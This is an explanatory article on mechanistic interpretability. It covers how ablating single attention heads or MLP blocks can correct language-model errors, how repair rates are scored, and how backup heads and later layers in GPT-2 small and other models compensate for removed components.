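# Single-module repair in language models: how often changing one component restores behaviour, and why correlated redundancy within a layer matters

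## What counts as a repair, and how it is measured

In single-module repair, a researcher takes a language model that has given a wrong or unwanted answer, switches off or replaces one small part of the network, and runs the same prompt again to see whether the right answer comes back. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's output through the parts that compute it. If one part out of several hundred is responsible for a mistake, the mistake is easier to explain and perhaps easier to fix. Often, changing one part doesn't restore the right answer. The mistake may depend on many parts at once, or several parts may carry near-copies of the same signal, so that removing one leaves enough of the signal to cause the mistake. A success rate for these repairs means little unless the reader knows what the researcher changed and what counted as a success.

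### How a transformer adds up an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and one MLP block, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. A module here is one attention head or one MLP block. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study because it is small, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

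The modules do not pass results directly to one another. Each adds its output to a running total at every token position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. At any depth the stream is simply the token's starting numbers plus everything that earlier layers have added. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, write the attention step of layer i as

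new stream = x_i + h_i,1(x_i) + h_i,2(x_i) + … + h_i,12(x_i)

where x_i is the stream on entering the layer and each h is one head. The MLP block then takes this updated stream as its input and adds an output of its own. After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the stream, and a final matrix converts it into one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's likeliest next token.

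Every head in that formula has the same input, x_i, so deleting one head cannot change what the others in its layer compute in that pass through the network. If an experimenter deletes head 9 of layer 9, the other eleven heads of layer 9 produce exactly the same outputs. The MLP block of layer 9 and every module in the layers above receive a changed input, so any of them may produce a different output. Heads in one layer can still resemble each other closely, and two of them may make the same word more likely on the same prompts.

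The first complication is that some models, including the Pythia family of research models, run attention and MLP side by side from the same input, as Oskin (2026) points out in *Through the Looking Glass*. In these models, the MLP block cannot respond to the heads of its own layer either. The second complication is the final normalisation, which divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the normalisation enlarges everything that remains. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) examined a head in the last layer of a small Pythia model on the tokens where it contributed most. When they replaced its output with one from unrelated text, the rescaling boosted the existing scores on about 91% of those tokens. Removing a head can therefore leave a smaller gap than its own output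 would suggest, even when no module comes after it.

### The margin

Wang and colleagues studied which name GPT-2 small predicts after a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right name is "Mary". The margin is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so it is positive when the model rates "Mary" as more likely. Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, the margin averaged 3.56 and was positive 99.3% of the time.

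Researchers like the margin because it is roughly additive, so a head that adds 1 to it adds about 1 whatever the other modules contribute. Probabilities are not additive in this way. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The sign convention varies between studies. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026), which investigates misplaced plus and minus signs in mathematics, uses a "sign lead", the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the alternative. This reverses the subtraction when the model errs, so a confident mistake has a large positive lead.

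### Three ways to take a module out

Ablating a module cancels its contribution by replacing its output in the sum with other numbers. One module that could be ablated is head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2 small, which is one of the heads that copy the name "Mary" into the output.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a reference set of texts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". This average keeps what the head contributes to all such sentences, for instance a general push towards names, but loses the part that singles out Mary. Resample ablation replaces the head's output in the Mary run with its output from one other run, such as the run on the Alice sentence. The head's output then promotes names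 that do not occur in the prompt.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into two terms, which makes the difference easy to see:

output on prompt x = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the average and δ(x) is the part that depends on the prompt. Zero ablation deletes both terms, mean ablation deletes only δ(x), and resample ablation keeps μ but replaces δ(x) with another prompt's δ. Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation because later modules may rely on μ as a constant offset and zero ablation gave them noisy results. Rarer variants include optimal ablation, which inserts whichever constant harms the model's predictions least, and adding random noise to the input (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026).

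Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all of these on one scale. Their unit is smaller than a module, typically a single neuron inside an MLP block. Let a be its activation on a prompt, a′ its activation on a twin prompt with the opposite answer, and m the midpoint between the two. Inserting the value v then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 erases what it carried about the answer, and −1 makes it carry the opposite answer. The dose produced by setting a neuron to zero depends on its activations on the original prompt (a) and the opposite prompt (a′). If a is 4 and a′ is −4, the dose is 0. If a is 6 and a′ is 2, the dose is −2, which pushes the neuron well past its value on the opposite prompt. Two experiments that both "zero" a component may therefore do quite different things to it, and the choice of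 method can change which modules look important.

### Activation patching

Activation patching also replaces a module's output, but with an output chosen to carry particular information. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The clean run uses the original prompt, where John gives the drink and "Mary" is right. The corrupted run uses a near-identical prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where "John" is right. In the patched run, the experimenter reruns the corrupted prompt but overwrites the output of one module, say head 9 of layer 9, with its output from the clean run. If the model now answers "Mary", that one output was enough to restore the clean answer.

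Outputs can also be copied from the corrupted run into the clean one, which is the same as resample ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that copying clean outputs in shows what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, whereas copying corrupted outputs in shows what the behaviour needs, and that a module can pass one test and fail the other.

The model makes no mistake in the Mary and John experiment. "John" is the correct answer to the corrupted prompt, and it counts as a failure only because the experimenter still scores for "Mary". When a model makes a real mistake, the experimenter has to find another run in which it behaved correctly, perhaps on a reworded question or in an undamaged copy of the same model. The result then depends partly on which run the experimenter chooses.

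### Two meanings of repair

Researchers use "repair" for two nearly opposite things. In single-module repair, the model starts out failing and the experimenter corrects it. For example, in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, a puzzle with a long chain of actions to track, and it often recalled the wrong name partway through. On ten such errors, zeroing any one of four attention heads raised the average probability of the right token by about 0.6. This tests whether a module sustains the failure, and each of those four heads largely did.

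In self-repair the model starts out working, the experimenter damages it, and the rest of the network partly makes up for the loss. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three main name-copying heads of GPT-2 small together. On their prompts the margin had been 2.57, and it changed by only 0.28, since other heads further on supplied the missing push. Rushing and Nanda measure the effect for one head as

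self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

where the direct effect is the amount that the head's own output adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A researcher who judged the head by ablation alone would credit it with 0.2 and miss more than half of its contribution. Ahmad and colleagues object to the word itself. On their account, certain later components oppose the signal all along, and deleting the signal merely releases that opposition, so nothing switches on to fix anything. The measurement problem is the same on either account: self-repair hides how much a module matters.

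Compensation by later modules can also undo a repair made by removing a component. Suppose a model prefers a wrong answer with a margin of −1.0, and one head contributes −1.5 to that margin. Removing the head should raise the margin to +0.5 and correct the answer. But if later modules offset 0.9 of that change, the margin ends at −0.4 and the answer stays wrong. The arithmetic is the same whether the original answer was right or wrong. A failed repair is therefore fairly weak evidence that the module had no part in the mistake.

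### Scoring a single attempt

The usual graded score is fractional recovery, which Zhang and Nanda compute from the margins of the three runs:

fractional recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the clean margin. With a clean margin of +3 and a corrupted margin of −3, a patch that reaches −1 scores 2/6, or 0.33. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) applies the same idea to heads that the experimenter zeroes and then partly restores, with the zeroed run replacing the corrupted one. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1. For single heads of a Llama model, they range from −0.019, slightly worse than no restoration, to 1.189, better than the undamaged model.

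A yes-or-no score is cruder and closer to what most people mean by a repair. With the margin taken as right answer minus wrong answer,

repair = 1 if the margin is below 0 before the change and above 0 after it; otherwise 0

A stricter criterion for repair requires the right answer to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, because an intervention may suppress the wrong answer but leave a third token with the highest score.

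The graded and yes-or-no scores can disagree badly. A patch flips the answer once its fractional recovery exceeds −corrupted / (clean − corrupted). That threshold is 0.5 for a clean margin of +3 and a corrupted margin of −3, 0.17 for +5 and −1, and 0.83 for +1 and −5. A module that always recovers 0.4 would repair only the second of these failures, which is the mildest. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that yes-or-no scores leave out modules that contribute a good deal without flipping the answer, and may give all the credit to whichever module happens to flip it. Fractional recovery can also mislead. A patch that damages the model until both names score equally brings the margin to 0, which counts as half recovered when the margins are +3 and −3.

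A changed answer is not always a corrected one, either, and counting changes only among failures can hide the damage an intervention does. Agarwal and colleagues subtracted a "minus sign" direction from the residual stream at several late layers of Llama-3.3-70B, a broader intervention than changing one module. In determinant solutions that contained a sign error, this flipped 42 minus signs, but 9 of those had been correct. It also turned 131 of 138 correct minus signs in other solutions into errors.

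### From single attempts to a rate

Suppose an experimenter has five failures and tries four modules on each, one at a time, for twenty attempts in all. The results below are invented.

| Module | Failure 1 | Failure 2 | Failure 3 | Failure 4 | Failure 5 | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no | no | 2 of 5 |
| B | no | yes | no | no | no | 1 of 5 |
| C | no | no | no | yes | no | 1 of 5 |
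| D | no | no | no | no | no | 0 of 5 |
| At least one module | yes | yes | no | yes | no | 3 of 5 |

With four modules and five failures, the repair rate depends on how the experimenter chooses the module. Always using module A repairs 2 of the 5 failures (40%), which measures how well a standing fix would work. Choosing the best module for each failure repairs 3 of 5 (60%), which measures how often some one-module fix exists. Across all 20 pairs of module and failure, 4 repairs succeed (20%), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attempt works. This all-pairs rate is the average of the four modules' own rates, so the best fixed module's rate cannot be lower, and choosing the best module for each failure does at least as well as any fixed module. Module B's one success adds to the all-pairs rate but does not raise the best-per-failure rate, because A already repairs the same failure.

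The best-module rate also depends heavily on how many modules the experimenter tries. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 784 attention heads. If removing any one head had an independent 0.5% chance of correcting a given wrong answer by luck, about 98% of failures would have at least one head whose removal "repairs" them. With only eight candidate heads, the figure would be about 4%. The all-pairs rate would be 0.5% in both cases.

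The repair rate also depends on which failures are counted. Li and colleagues built a table much like the one above, with eight candidate heads for this Qwen model and a yes or no for every error, to train a small classifier that picks which head to remove. They dropped the errors that no candidate head repaired, which they describe as a small part of the data. That is reasonable for training a classifier, but it makes the best-module rate on the remaining errors 100% by construction. The classifier's success rate is more informative. On held-out errors from the same tasks, removing the one head it picked repaired the error 79.6% of the time. Dropping failures 3 and 5 from the invented table would likewise raise module A's rate from 40% to 67% without adding any repairs. Agarwal and colleagues guarded against this by fixing their exclusions and denominators before they had any held-out results.

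## GPT-2's name-completion circuit and its backup heads

The Mary and John sentences belong to a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues chose the task because a short rule solves it, and tried to find every attention head in GPT-2 small that takes part. When they removed the heads that seemed to do the main job, the model still answered "Mary" almost as before. They concluded that other heads had taken over, which is where the idea of backup heads comes from. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, call this the first known example of self-repair. IOI remains the most replicated task in research on such circuits, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for finding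 them.

### The heads and their roles

A circuit is a set of modules that together produce one behaviour. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit carry out a three-step rule: find all the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the name that remains. Heads in the early and middle layers detect that "John" occurs twice. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 then steer the attention of later heads away from "John". Finally, heads in layers 9 to 11, the last three of the model's twelve layers (numbered from 0), copy "Mary" into the output. Researchers write 9.6 for head 6 of layer 9.

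| Role | Heads | Effect on the margin for "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Large and positive |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Large and negative |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Small, but larger once the name movers are gone |

To find the name movers, Wang and colleagues measured each head's direct effect on the output. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and kept every other head's output unchanged so that no other head could pass on the change or compensate for it. Only a few late heads moved the margin much. The three name movers attend mainly to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59. They also copy names in general. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in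 over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

The two negative name movers attend to the same name and push its score down. It is unclear why a model would learn to do this, but Wang and colleagues speculate that it hedges against confident wrong answers, which training penalises heavily.

If the circuit works by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the part where John gives something, so that both names occurred twice. The model then rated the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, against 0.7% on ordinary IOI sentences. Adding another "John" in the same place did not raise the error rate (0.4%). Nearly all later work on the circuit concerns sentences that the model gets right, rather than these errors. IOI is therefore mostly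 evidence about how hard it is to remove a behaviour, which is the same problem experimenters face when the behaviour is an error.

### The backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the backups while looking for name movers they might have missed. They removed all three name movers at once, using mean ablation, and the margin fell by only 5%. When they repeated the direct-effect measurement in the damaged model, heads that had contributed little before were the main contributors.

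They kept eight of these heads and called them backup name movers. A head qualified if its effect exceeded 2% and it had no other role in the circuit, a choice they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to "John", and one attends to the second "John". The researchers guessed that the compensation comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so trains the model to tolerate their loss. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of the negative heads' suppressing behaviour, which contributes to the compensation, in models trained without dropout.

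A backup head can change its output in response to the removal of a name mover only if it sits in a later layer. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 share a layer with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and come before 10.0, so removing the name movers cannot change their outputs. Ahmad and colleagues left these two heads out of their test of how the circuit responds to losing 9.6 and 9.9. Any growth in the measured effect of 9.0 and 9.7 must come from the final normalisation or from later modules that read their output. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not of 10.0, and only 11.2 and 11.9 can respond to all three. The list of backups therefore mixes heads that change what they do after the damage with heads that keep supplying a similar signal.

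For the heads that do change, McDougall and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism. The name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream, which later heads read to determine where to attend. Backup heads attend less to a name that the name movers have copied, while negative heads attend more to it and suppress it. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backups copy more and the negative heads suppress less. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair in later heads. Ahmad and colleagues interpret both groups as standing counterweights to the name movers. The exact signal that controls the backups is still unknown. Most backup heads hardly responded when McDougall and colleagues deleted the part of the name movers' output that directly promotes "Mary", so they must be reading something else.

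MLP blocks show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues found that the model still performed well when they removed any one MLP block after the first. Removing all eleven took the average margin to −1.1, so the model now favoured "John". An experimenter who tested these blocks one at a time would conclude that none mattered much.

### Eleven heads removed together

Gong and colleagues measured the redundancy by comparing single ablations with joint ones. The intact model's margin on their prompts was 2.57, and each entry below is the drop in that margin after ablation.

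| Heads removed | Single effects added up | Effect of removing them together | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

Removing either group of heads alone does little damage, slightly less than the sum of the effects of removing each head individually. Removing both groups does 1.9 times the damage given by the corresponding sum. For random sets of heads of the same size, the joint effect roughly equals the sum of the individual effects.

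The fall of 0.28 is 11% of the margin, about twice the 5% in the original experiment. Gong and colleagues set the heads to zero and used one sentence template, whereas Wang and colleagues inserted averages and used many templates. A difference of this size is not surprising, since *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows, using the same circuit, that such scores depend strongly on the ablation method.

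The excess damage has an exact expansion. For two heads A and B, the interaction is whatever the single effects leave unexplained:

I(A,B) = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

With three heads there are three pair terms and also a triple term, which is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting every single effect and every pair term. Continuing in this way, for any set of heads,

joint effect = single effects + pair terms + triple terms + …

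with one term for every possible subset. This is pure bookkeeping, so it holds for any model, however nonlinear. It also grows quickly. Eleven heads have 55 pairs and 2,047 terms in total, which is why nobody measures them all. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use a similar expansion to show that hidden interactions make the backup heads look unimportant in activation patching.

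The interactions among the three name movers sum to 0.28 − 0.30 = −0.02, and those among the eight backups sum to 0.30 − 0.37 = −0.07. Interactions that include at least one head from each group sum to 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. More than half of the joint damage therefore comes from combinations of name movers and backups, which ablating one head at a time cannot reveal.

Suppose an experimenter wanted to stop the model from answering "Mary". The average margin would have to fall by more than 2.57, but removing one name mover lowers it by only 0.10 on average. Even with all eleven heads removed, the average margin is still 1.27, and the model still chooses "Mary" on about 71% of prompts. Single-module repair by searching over heads would therefore fix almost nothing here, even though researchers know which heads copy the name.

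In the intact model, the three name movers contribute 2.52 directly to the margin, the eight backups 0.57 and the other 133 heads −0.77. Removing the name movers raises the backups' contribution to 1.68 and the other heads' to 0.39. The backups make up about 1.1 of the lost 2.5, and the other heads, which include the two negative name movers, make up about 1.2. So the backups supply only about half of the compensation, some of which is rescaling by the final normalisation.

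### Conditional co-ablation

If single ablations miss the backups, one obvious remedy is to ablate heads in combination. Testing every combination is out of the question, so Gong and colleagues propose a shortcut that they call conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. The analyst begins with a set of heads already known to matter, here the three name movers, and tests every other head twice:

1. Remove the candidate head from the intact model and record how all the logits change. This is its effect with the main heads present.
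2. Put the candidate back, remove the three main heads together, and record the logits as a new starting point.
3. Remove the candidate as well, and record how the logits change from that starting point. This is its effect with the main heads absent.
4. Subtract the size of the effect in step 1 from the size of the effect in step 3, and rank the candidates by this growth.

The size of an effect covers the whole vocabulary, so the method doesn't need to be told that "Mary" is the right answer. If v_i is the change in the logit of token i, and p_i is that token's probability in the intact model, then

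size = Σ p_i (v_i − v̄)²

where v̄ is the average change weighted by the same probabilities. The result is averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit equally has size zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities alone. Changes to likely tokens count most.

Subtracting the effect in the intact model keeps heads that matter equally in both conditions from ranking high. A head that detects the repeated "John", for example, may have a large effect whether or not the name movers are present. In the expansion, the change in a candidate's effect is the sum of every interaction term that links it to at least one main head. With three main heads, there are seven such terms per candidate (three pairs, three triples and one quadruple), and the method obtains their sum without measuring each one. For the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, it takes 283 passes through the prompt set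 beyond the intact one.

The documented backups do grow in this way. Removing one of them lowers the margin by an average of 0.046 in the intact model, 0.059 with one name mover already removed, 0.083 with two removed, and 0.102 with all three removed. The effect of removing randomly chosen heads stays close to zero throughout. The growth is gradual, with no sign of a sudden jump when the last name mover is removed. The backups also appear to compensate for one another. Removing all eight after the name movers lowers the margin by 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02, which is more than eight times the average individual effect (8 × 0.102 ≈ 0.82).

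### Why a dormant backup looks irrelevant

Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are undetectable in the intact model by the usual scores. Their proof uses a tiny invented model whose output contains a signal w, for instance a push towards "Mary":

output = base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w

Here q is 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are absent, and b is the activation of a backup head, normally 1. A second head, n, also has an activation of 1, but it has no effect because it does not appear in the formula.

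With the main heads present, q is 1 and the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Removing either the backup or n changes nothing, and neither does slightly changing either activation. Gradient-based methods, which estimate an ablation's effect from the output's sensitivity to small changes, therefore score both heads zero. The two heads also have the same activation, so any score computed only from activation, gradient and ablation effect must rank them equally.

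Removing the main heads sets q to 0. The bracket then equals b, and the backup alone supplies the full signal. Removing the backup as well deletes the signal, while removing n still does nothing. The backup and n already differed before the main heads were removed, but only in what would happen after such a failure.

The proof covers a perfectly dormant backup and those three measurements. Real backups are easier to detect. The eight backup heads in GPT-2 small contribute 0.57 to the margin before anything is removed, and they attend to "Mary" nearly six times as strongly as other heads. Someone who already knows that name-copying heads attend to the right name can find most of them without ablation. The proof matters more for an unfamiliar mistake, where the researcher does not know what a backup's attention should look like.

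### How well the method finds the backups

Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. CoAx reached 0.941. Among standard scores that use only the intact model, the best was a gradient-based score at 0.665, while plain single-head ablation reached 0.603. Measuring effects after removing the name movers, without subtracting the effects from before, gave 0.758. Most of the improvement comes from comparing effects before and after removing the name movers, since a gradient method that makes the same comparison scored 0.938.

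A ranking can have a high AUC and still give a mediocre shortlist, because 133 of the 141 candidates are not backups. CoAx's top eight included only four of the eight documented backups, and its top twenty included about six.

CoAx's ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage their removal does. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the margin and in how far they moved the output. With these sets in place of the name movers, the AUC dropped to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Depth doesn't explain the result either. All the backups are in the last three layers, but CoAx still scored 0.909 when it ranked only heads from those layers.

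Gong and colleagues then tested whether the selected heads compensate for the loss of the name movers. They removed the name movers and held CoAx's top eight heads at their original outputs, so that those heads could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90. Holding the documented backups fixed lowered it by 0.57, and holding eight random heads fixed lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. CoAx had evidently found heads beyond the documented backups that also compensate.

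Gong and colleagues also measured incompleteness, an idea from the original paper by Wang and colleagues. That paper pointed out that if a model contains two parallel circuits and either is enough, an explanation that mentions only one will look perfect until someone removes that circuit. A complete circuit should respond to damage as the whole model does. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from the full model and from a circuit without backups, and found that the resulting falls in margin differed by 0.47. Adding CoAx's eight heads to the circuit cut the difference to 0.24, smaller than the 0.30 for the documented circuit, while adding random heads left it at about 0.50.

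That result is less specific than it sounds, because the simpler ranking, which skips the subtraction and finds far fewer of the documented backups, reduced the gap further, to 0.18. Evidently, the wrong heads can also match the size of the response. The documented circuit is also incomplete by a harsher standard. Wang and colleagues searched for the sets of heads whose removal would most expose a difference between their circuit and the full model, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin.

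### Other models, and what the analyst must already know

No other model has a documented list of backup heads, so tests on other models are indirect. Gong and colleagues gave eight models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, random token sequences that repeat once. Models predict the repeated half with the help of induction heads, which find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The researchers removed each model's four strongest induction heads plus ten heads chosen by CoAx, and compared the damage with that from removing the same four induction heads plus ten random heads.

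CoAx's choices did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as random ones across all eight models. Its advantage mostly disappears when compared with stronger selection methods. Averaged over the six model families, CoAx's factor was 6.7, while the gradient-based score that had reached only 0.665 on the IOI backups averaged 6.9. Choosing heads by single ablation did better than CoAx in three of the eight models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also raises CoAx's average considerably, and without it the average is about 3.6. The experiment shows that further heads support the same behaviour in larger models, but it gives little reason to prefer CoAx for finding them.

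In GPT-2 small, the researchers repeated the freezing test one head at a time, with four kinds of main heads and three prompt forms for each. Heads that grew more tended to carry more of the compensation in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, so a head's growth is a weak guide to its share.

The method also requires the analyst to supply the main set. This set can be incomplete, since a single name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94. Wrong entries do more harm. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Earlier researchers had already identified the name movers for IOI, but anyone repairing a new mistake has to find the first responsible head before this method can help find its substitutes, and redundancy can make that first head hard to spot.

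CoAx's AUC of 0.941 is weaker evidence than it appears because of the labels used to calculate it. They cover only eight heads in one small model, and Wang and colleagues chose the cut-off arbitrarily. Wang and colleagues also identified the heads by removing the name movers, which is close to what CoAx does. Ranking heads by how much their direct push towards "Mary" grows after this removal, much as in the original discovery, scores even higher, at 0.971. To address the circularity, Gong and colleagues built a second list from the intact model alone, selecting heads that attend to the right name and copy names but contribute little to the margin. Three of the five heads on this list were also on the original. CoAx scored 0.983 on the second list, against 0.444 for single-head ablation.

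## How later layers respond when one module is removed

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found behaviour similar to that of GPT-2 small's backup heads in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it recalled facts. Later work confirms that the rest of a network often makes up for part of what an ablation removes. Researchers still disagree about whether the compensating parts become active after the ablation or were already counteracting the removed signal.

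### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues gave the model 1,209 unfinished statements such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated either one MLP block or all the attention heads in one layer, which together are a larger unit than a module. For each ablation they compared the layer's direct and total effects on the token that the intact model rated most likely. The total effect is how far ablating the layer moves that token's logit when every later layer can react. They used resample ablation and averaged over 15 substitute prompts.

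For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer deletes its direct contribution to the output and also takes away information that later layers use.

To find out what made up the difference, the researchers ablated one layer and remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. When they removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 promoted the answer much more strongly, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. Many of the late MLP blocks suppress the leading token in the intact model, and they suppressed it less once attention layer 18 no longer promoted it.

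These two kinds of compensation are hard to tell apart by ablation, as an invented example shows. Suppose a layer adds 2 to the answer's logit. If a later MLP block always subtracts whatever that layer added, the net contribution is 0 with or without the layer. If a later attention layer instead adds 2 only when the original contribution is missing, the net contribution is 2 either way. Ablating the layer has no effect on the logit in either case, but the signal reaches the output only in the second.

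Over the whole dataset, compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer with a direct effect of 2 would have a total effect of about 0.6. Compensation tracked the direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Nearly all the compensation there came from MLP blocks, whereas attention contributed more when earlier layers were ablated.

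DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so self-repair does not require dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break parts of a network even without dropout, which would favour networks that tolerate such failures.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is a large change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text, so Rushing and Nanda removed one head at a time from Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models on ordinary text. They used a million tokens for most of the smaller models. Since most heads matter on only a few tokens, they averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. These averages describe each head only where it is most useful, on tokens that other modules are probably also helping to predict correctly.

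The model partly compensated for the removal of many late heads, but removing them still lowered the correct token's logit on average. The effects on individual tokens were much less consistent. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. For one late head in Pythia-410M, the amount it contributed to a token had no clear relation to the effect of removing it. A fixed rule, such as late heads getting 70% of their effect back, doesn't fit this evidence, and Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation.

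One mechanism they did pin down is the final normalisation. If an ablation changes the number it divides by from S to S′ and no later module reacts, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the removed head contributed 0.5, and the stream shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2% rescaling restores 0.19 of the lost 0.5 because it applies to the entire remaining logit of 9.5, which is much larger than the head's contribution.

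The ablation method affects how often this boost occurs. For the last-layer Pythia head mentioned earlier, the share of tokens with a boost rose from 91% under resample ablation to 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, after limiting each token's figure to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair restored 60% of a direct effect and normalisation restored 30%, normalisation would account for half of the self-repair. They treat the estimate as a sign that normalisation matters, not as a precise measurement.

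Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the MLP response to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, whose MLP blocks have 11,008 neurons each, the strongest compensating neuron restored 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

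The neurons that compensate vary from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their changes largely cancelled out.

One explanation that Rushing and Nanda discuss is that the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer corrects the errors left in it. If an early head fails to correct an error, a later head can. Some heads do behave this way. When the researchers fed the output of one GPT-2 Medium head back into its own input, its contribution shrank, as though the error had already been corrected. But they also had the impression that later heads compensate little or not at all for induction heads.

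### Opposition that exists before the ablation

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair does have a single explanation, the standing opposition described earlier. A single ablation cannot test this, because it only compares the signal at full strength with its absence. A unit that switches on when the signal disappears can look the same at those two points as a unit that weakens steadily with the signal. The researchers therefore varied the signal's strength in steps.

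They asked four open instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether short factual statements were true. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the claimed fact. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. They set the core to various doses on the scale introduced earlier, where 1 means intact and −1 means reversed.

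At each dose λ they measured what a later unit contributed. They replaced the unit's activation with its value on the twin statement, with the core dosed in the same way there, and recorded how far the margin for the right answer fell. The units were single neurons or similarly small parts of heads and MLP blocks. For most of them, the contribution E roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

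Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no information about the answer, and γ (gamma) measures how strongly the unit depends on the core. A unit with negative γ is a counterweight, since its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A unit with positive γ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on and contributes less as that signal weakens.

One neuron in the last layer of the Qwen model has own = −1.79 and γ = −1.16.

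| Dose of the core | Calculation | Neuron's contribution to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −1.79 − 1.16 | −2.95 |
| 0 (signal erased) | −1.79 | −1.79 |
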